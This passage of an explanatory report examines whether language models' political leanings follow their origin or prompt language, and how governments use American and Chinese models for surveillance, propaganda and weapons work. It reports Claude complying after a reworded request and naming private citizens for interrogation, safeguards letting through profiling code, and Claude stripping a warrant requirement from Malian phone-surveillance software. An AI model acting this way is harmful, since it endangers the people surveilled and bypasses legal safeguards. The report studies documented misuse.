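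Google meanwhile restricted Gemini's answers about elections in India. The timing suggests it was responding to the pressure, but it had announced similar limits for the United States the previous December and may have planned the Indian ones before the complaint.

### Origin or language?

In the study by Buyl and colleagues, models' answers varied with both the models' origin and the prompt language. The main dimension of difference, from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7% of the variation. Answers in English, French and Spanish were mostly towards the progressive end, and those in Arabic, Chinese and Russian towards the conservative end. Differences between regions broadly resembled differences between their languages, and the combined effect of origin and language was stronger than either alone. Gemini and Grok were still far apart, although both are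 American.

Bladon and Bent found more support for an effect of origin. They compared seven models before and after post-training, and six moved in the direction expected from the developer's region. Alibaba's Qwen went from nearly neutral to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Six out of seven is weak evidence, though, because seven coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, one time in eight.

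For Western developers, the expected direction was against China, which is not the same as favouring their own country. Switching to Chinese made five of the seven post-trained models more favourable to China, but the effect was not clearly larger than in the versions without post-training.

In other tests, origin appears to matter little. *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (2024) found no statistically significant link between a developer's region and its models' leanings on American political questions. Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, had four models vote on 5,555 United Nations resolutions in English. GPT-5 voted for 96% of the 2,104 resolutions that the United States opposed and China and Russia supported, while DeepSeek voted for 36%. The resolutions often state principles that few people dispute, such as a right to food, so voting for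 one does not necessarily show sympathy with China or Russia.

A single model can give considerably different answers in different languages. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026), Chupilkin had GPT, Claude and Gemini models assess 20 statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages, and the balance between Russian and Ukrainian positions varied with the language. The effect on broader ideology may be modest. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports shifts of about 0.5 to 0.8 points on a political compass, which usually left the order of the ideological groups unchanged.

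A model adapted for a country does not necessarily favour that country's position. In *Friend or Foe?* (2026), a Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least when the prompts were in Russian, while a Russian-oriented one rejected it most strongly.

Origin therefore matters most where a government punishes particular statements, as with Bucha or Tiananmen, while language matters at least as much for general values. Models from different countries also differ in training data and engineering, which makes the effect of law hard to isolate. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by changing only the country named in a request. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional place. Researchers could run the same test on Alice with Russia and on Jais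 with the UAE.

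## Which governments use which models for surveillance, propaganda and force?

In 2025 and 2026, people working for the Chinese, Russian, Iranian, Emirati and Malian states used American chatbots for surveillance or propaganda. They used the models mostly for clerical and programming work, such as translating posts, drafting reports and writing software, so testing the models' political opinions would have revealed little about these uses. Chinese police and soldiers also use Chinese models, and American agencies use American ones. A model's country of origin is a poor guide to which governments use it, but the public record probably exaggerates how often governments use foreign models, because American developers publish reports on misuse and Chinese developers publish nothing comparable.

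### Language models and older tools

Most automated surveillance predates chatbots. Face recognition compares a picture of a face with stored ones, and similar programs read number plates or count people in a crowd. ChinaFile, an online magazine, analysed some 76,000 Chinese government procurement notices for surveillance technology, issued between 2004 and May 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. Language models do work that used to need a clerk, a translator or a programmer.

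In *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*, Olcott (2026) reported for the Financial Times that local governments in China were installing AI meant to track people and predict unrest. She relied on more than a dozen procurement documents and on interviews with people familiar with the contracts. According to a summary by AI Directory, the new systems use language models alongside image recognition, and police can search video by typing text.

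The China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a Fujian Police Academy patent for a system that uses cameras, sound sensors and official reports to warn police when a crowd might become a protest. Older kinds of machine learning could do this without a language model, and a patent doesn't show that any police force uses the system.

### Chinese models in China's army, police and censorship

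Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of Chinese military procurement documents from a six-month period that asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Reuters saw a dozen such tenders from 2025 and only one that named Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Taipei Times (2025). These are small numbers for a procurement platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. A tender also shows only that an office wanted to buy a tool, not that it used one. Some military researchers want DeepSeek used throughout the chain of command, while others warn that its V3 model sometimes assigns targets too aggressively.

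Police are testing DeepSeek for analysing video, combining case records and advising officers on the street. Cheung and Lau write that most of these projects are pilots and that police use DeepSeek mainly for drafting documents and other basic tasks. Their source for the claim about basic tasks is a 2024 book that predates DeepSeek-R1, so it is weak evidence of how police use the model now.

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, names the Chinese company iFlytek as a major supplier of language-model systems for policing, courts and prisons. In The New York Times' *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream*, an iFlytek director says the company's software can analyse emergency calls and infer when someone is hinting at a crime, though this is a sales claim rather than a test result. *The party's AI* also reports that the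 Chinese government is developing models to monitor communications in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, because DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle these languages too poorly for the task.

AI now does much of China's online censorship, and Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship systems to smaller companies. Ryan and colleagues concluded from more than 100 job advertisements for censors that humans still supply political and cultural judgement. Some of the software may be older classifiers, but a leaked dataset that TechCrunch described in March 2025 clearly involved a language model. It held 133,000 pieces of text, on subjects such as corruption and rural poverty, for a model to check for sensitive content. TechCrunch could not tell who had built the dataset.

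### Chinese officials on American chatbots

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

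ChatGPT's contribution was therefore mostly editing. The user's reports mentioned 300 operators in one province and trials of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and an image-recognition model. OpenAI could not confirm these claims, but found one of the campaign's hashtags online, with almost no audience. In another report, the user wrote that a unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, fewer than 150 of which received over 300 shares or comments.

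Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more direct surveillance. A municipal cyber police unit used Claude to query a government surveillance database and write daily reports on sensitive incidents. In a linked case, a police academy student asked for a report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after the student reworded the request, it complied and named ten private citizens for measures such as interrogation and close monitoring.

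The users of another group of accounts compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong followers and Taiwanese Presbyterians, including scandals that could give officials leverage over them. They told Claude to adopt "China's standpoint" and to call the Tibetan administration in exile illegal and separatist. An American model can therefore produce Party language when instructed to, regardless of what it would tell an ordinary user about Tibet. Anthropic reports that a single office had taken over the work of many teams of analysts and was producing thousands of investigations a month. Anthropic could not observe the office, so it presumably learned this from what the users typed.

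A third operation tried to recruit informants with access to Uyghur fighters in Syria. The operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. Claude declined some requests, including one for help with covert interrogation.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that AI makes surveillance cheaper and more efficient but does not fundamentally change whom governments target, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). That fits these cases, in which the targets were groups Beijing has long watched. But cheaper surveillance can still reach more people, because an office that can produce thousands of files no longer has to focus on prominent dissidents.

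### Russian, Iranian and Emirati propaganda

OpenAI and Anthropic have each linked an operation to Politology, a Russian successor to the influence arm of the Wagner mercenary group. In Anthropic's case, a Russian speaker in the Central African Republic used Claude to turn pro-Russian talking points into radio scripts, draft employment contracts that required loyalty to Russia, and forge government documents. Claude refused to name real people as militants.

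The other operation, in Latin America, is the first of two described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026). Its operators ran a sham research centre whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI saw signs of a connection to Politology but did not formally attribute the campaign to anyone.

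The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They also used it to help fake leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. OpenAI placed the campaign in the fifth of six categories of reach, the highest it has given an operation it disrupted. That rating covers the whole campaign, including the work of unwitting employees, so it doesn't measure what ChatGPT added.

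In the second operation, Iranian users invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and draft pitches to editors. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, but the campaign's AI-written social media comments drew little attention. Government involvement is likely but unproven, because OpenAI did not identify who was behind the accounts. Anthropic had better evidence of state involvement for three other Iranian accounts, whose users repeatedly named the state propaganda institutions they worked for.

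AI sometimes contributes very little to what an influence campaign publishes. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts. ChatGPT had not written the institute's website, and 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled were copies of other people's work, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*.

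Governments friendly to Washington also appear in these reports. Anthropic links one operation with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The user ran about 300 fake accounts and had Claude write UN Human Rights Council testimony about Sudan that never mentioned the UAE. Anthropic writes in one passage that someone delivered ghost-written testimony at a live session, but in another that it cannot confirm the UAE testimony reached its audience.

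Only four of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's report trace to a government or its media. The other five served paying clients, domestic political causes or an exiled opposition group, so governments are not behind every propaganda campaign that uses AI.

### Software for surveillance and weapons

A consultant working for Mali's intelligence service used Claude as the main programmer of Lakana 360, a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. At his request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part of the software that writes an intelligence file on any phone number. Anthropic banned the account, but the system runs on Malian computers with other models, so the ban did not stop it.

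Two units associated with Iran's domestic security agencies also used Claude to write software. One built a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that collected people's identities from social networks. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many requests for software to do the profiling. A model that gives excellent answers about press freedom can still write such code, which contains no political opinions.

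Foreign users have also used Claude, an American model, for weapons work. A Chinese defence researcher, whom Anthropic links to institutions including the army's Academy of Military Sciences, used it to write software for jamming radars and suppressing air defences. The researcher later changed the software's default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, and went back to it within hours of an apparently failed test to find out what had gone wrong. Russian freelancers used Claude to develop a swarm of attack drones that could choose human targets and detonate without approval. They claimed to have state funding, which Anthropic could not verify.

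### American immigration agents, police and soldiers

American agencies mostly buy AI openly, so the evidence comes from contracts, official inventories and the press instead of threat reports. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) awarded Palantir about $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, a system for selecting people to deport and tracking their departure. 404 Media reported in January 2026 that another Palantir tool, ELITE, shows agents a map of possible targets and scores how likely each target's address is to be correct.

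Matching records and scoring addresses does not require a language model. ICE's clearest use of one is a Palantir service that summarises and translates tips from the public, listed in the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory published the same month. The inventory does not name the commercial language models the service uses. ICE also uses Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app that relies on technology from the Japanese company NEC.

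Ryan and colleagues argue that AI usually causes harm in democracies through neglect, whereas China causes it deliberately. That describes a faulty welfare algorithm better than it describes ICE's tools, which the agency bought to find people to deport. A more convincing difference is that people in the United States can challenge a deportation in court and journalists can publish an agency's manuals, although both may come too late to help the person affected.

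Some American police forces use Draft One, software made by Axon, to write reports from body-camera audio using an OpenAI model. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that Draft One did not keep its first drafts. A defence lawyer therefore could not tell which words came from the officer and which from the model.

The US military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine satellite images, drone video and other intelligence. Maven began in 2017 as an image-recognition project and later added language models, including Claude. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that American forces had used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but its exact role is unclear. In March the Washington Post reported that Maven, with Claude, had helped propose and rank targets in the war with Iran. Both newspapers relied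 on unnamed sources.

Israel's military also uses American models. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was almost 200 times as high as just before the Hamas attack of October 2023. The military used the technology partly to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, then checked the results against its own targeting systems.

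### Developer's country against user's government

The table includes only language models and cases with a known or probable government user, so it leaves out the Yemeni rocket and the Russian drones. "None found" means only that the evidence above contains no such case.

| User's government | American models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| China | ChatGPT and Claude: files on dissidents, propaganda reports, radar-jamming software | DeepSeek, Qwen and iFlytek: military tenders, police work |
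| Russia | ChatGPT and Claude: radio scripts, forged documents, state news | None found |
| Iran | ChatGPT and Claude: fake journalists, surveillance tools | None found |
| United Arab Emirates | Claude: fake accounts, UN testimony | None found |
| Mali | Claude: phone surveillance software | None found |
| Israel | OpenAI models through Microsoft: translating intercepted messages | None found |
| United States | Claude, OpenAI models and unnamed commercial models: targeting, police reports, immigration tips | None found |

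Eight cells contain a case, seven of them in the American column. In six of the eight, the developer and the government come from different countries. China, Russia and Iran use American models, as do the US government and its allies.

Origin is a better guide to whom a developer serves willingly. American and Israeli agencies obtained these models as customers, although the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that even a willing supplier may object to some uses. Russian and Iranian users hid their locations with virtual private networks, and OpenAI and Anthropic banned the accounts they found. A ban works only while the developer controls access. Klein told Axios that some banned or blocked users had moved to open-weight models, which developers cannot withdraw.

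### What the sources miss

The American column is fuller partly because OpenAI and Anthropic look for misuse and publish what they find, but they see only what happens on their own services. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* warns that more sophisticated users may choose open models or other providers to avoid detection. OpenAI learned of the Chinese police trials of DeepSeek only because someone pasted a report about them into ChatGPT.

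These reports are also selective about what they count as misuse. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical. Its chapter on weapons covers users who broke its rules in China, Russia and Yemen, but not the Pentagon's authorised use of Claude. Both companies benefit from appearing vigilant. Their evidence often includes boasts that operators wrote to impress their superiors.

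Other sources have different gaps. Leaked files may show how a system works without showing who ran it, as with the censorship dataset. Tenders reveal plans only in countries that publish them, so China and the United States are easier to study than a government that buys in secret. The largest gap is in the use of open-weight models, because nobody keeps a central record of who runs them. An intelligence service in any country could use Qwen or Llama on its own computers every day without appearing in the table.
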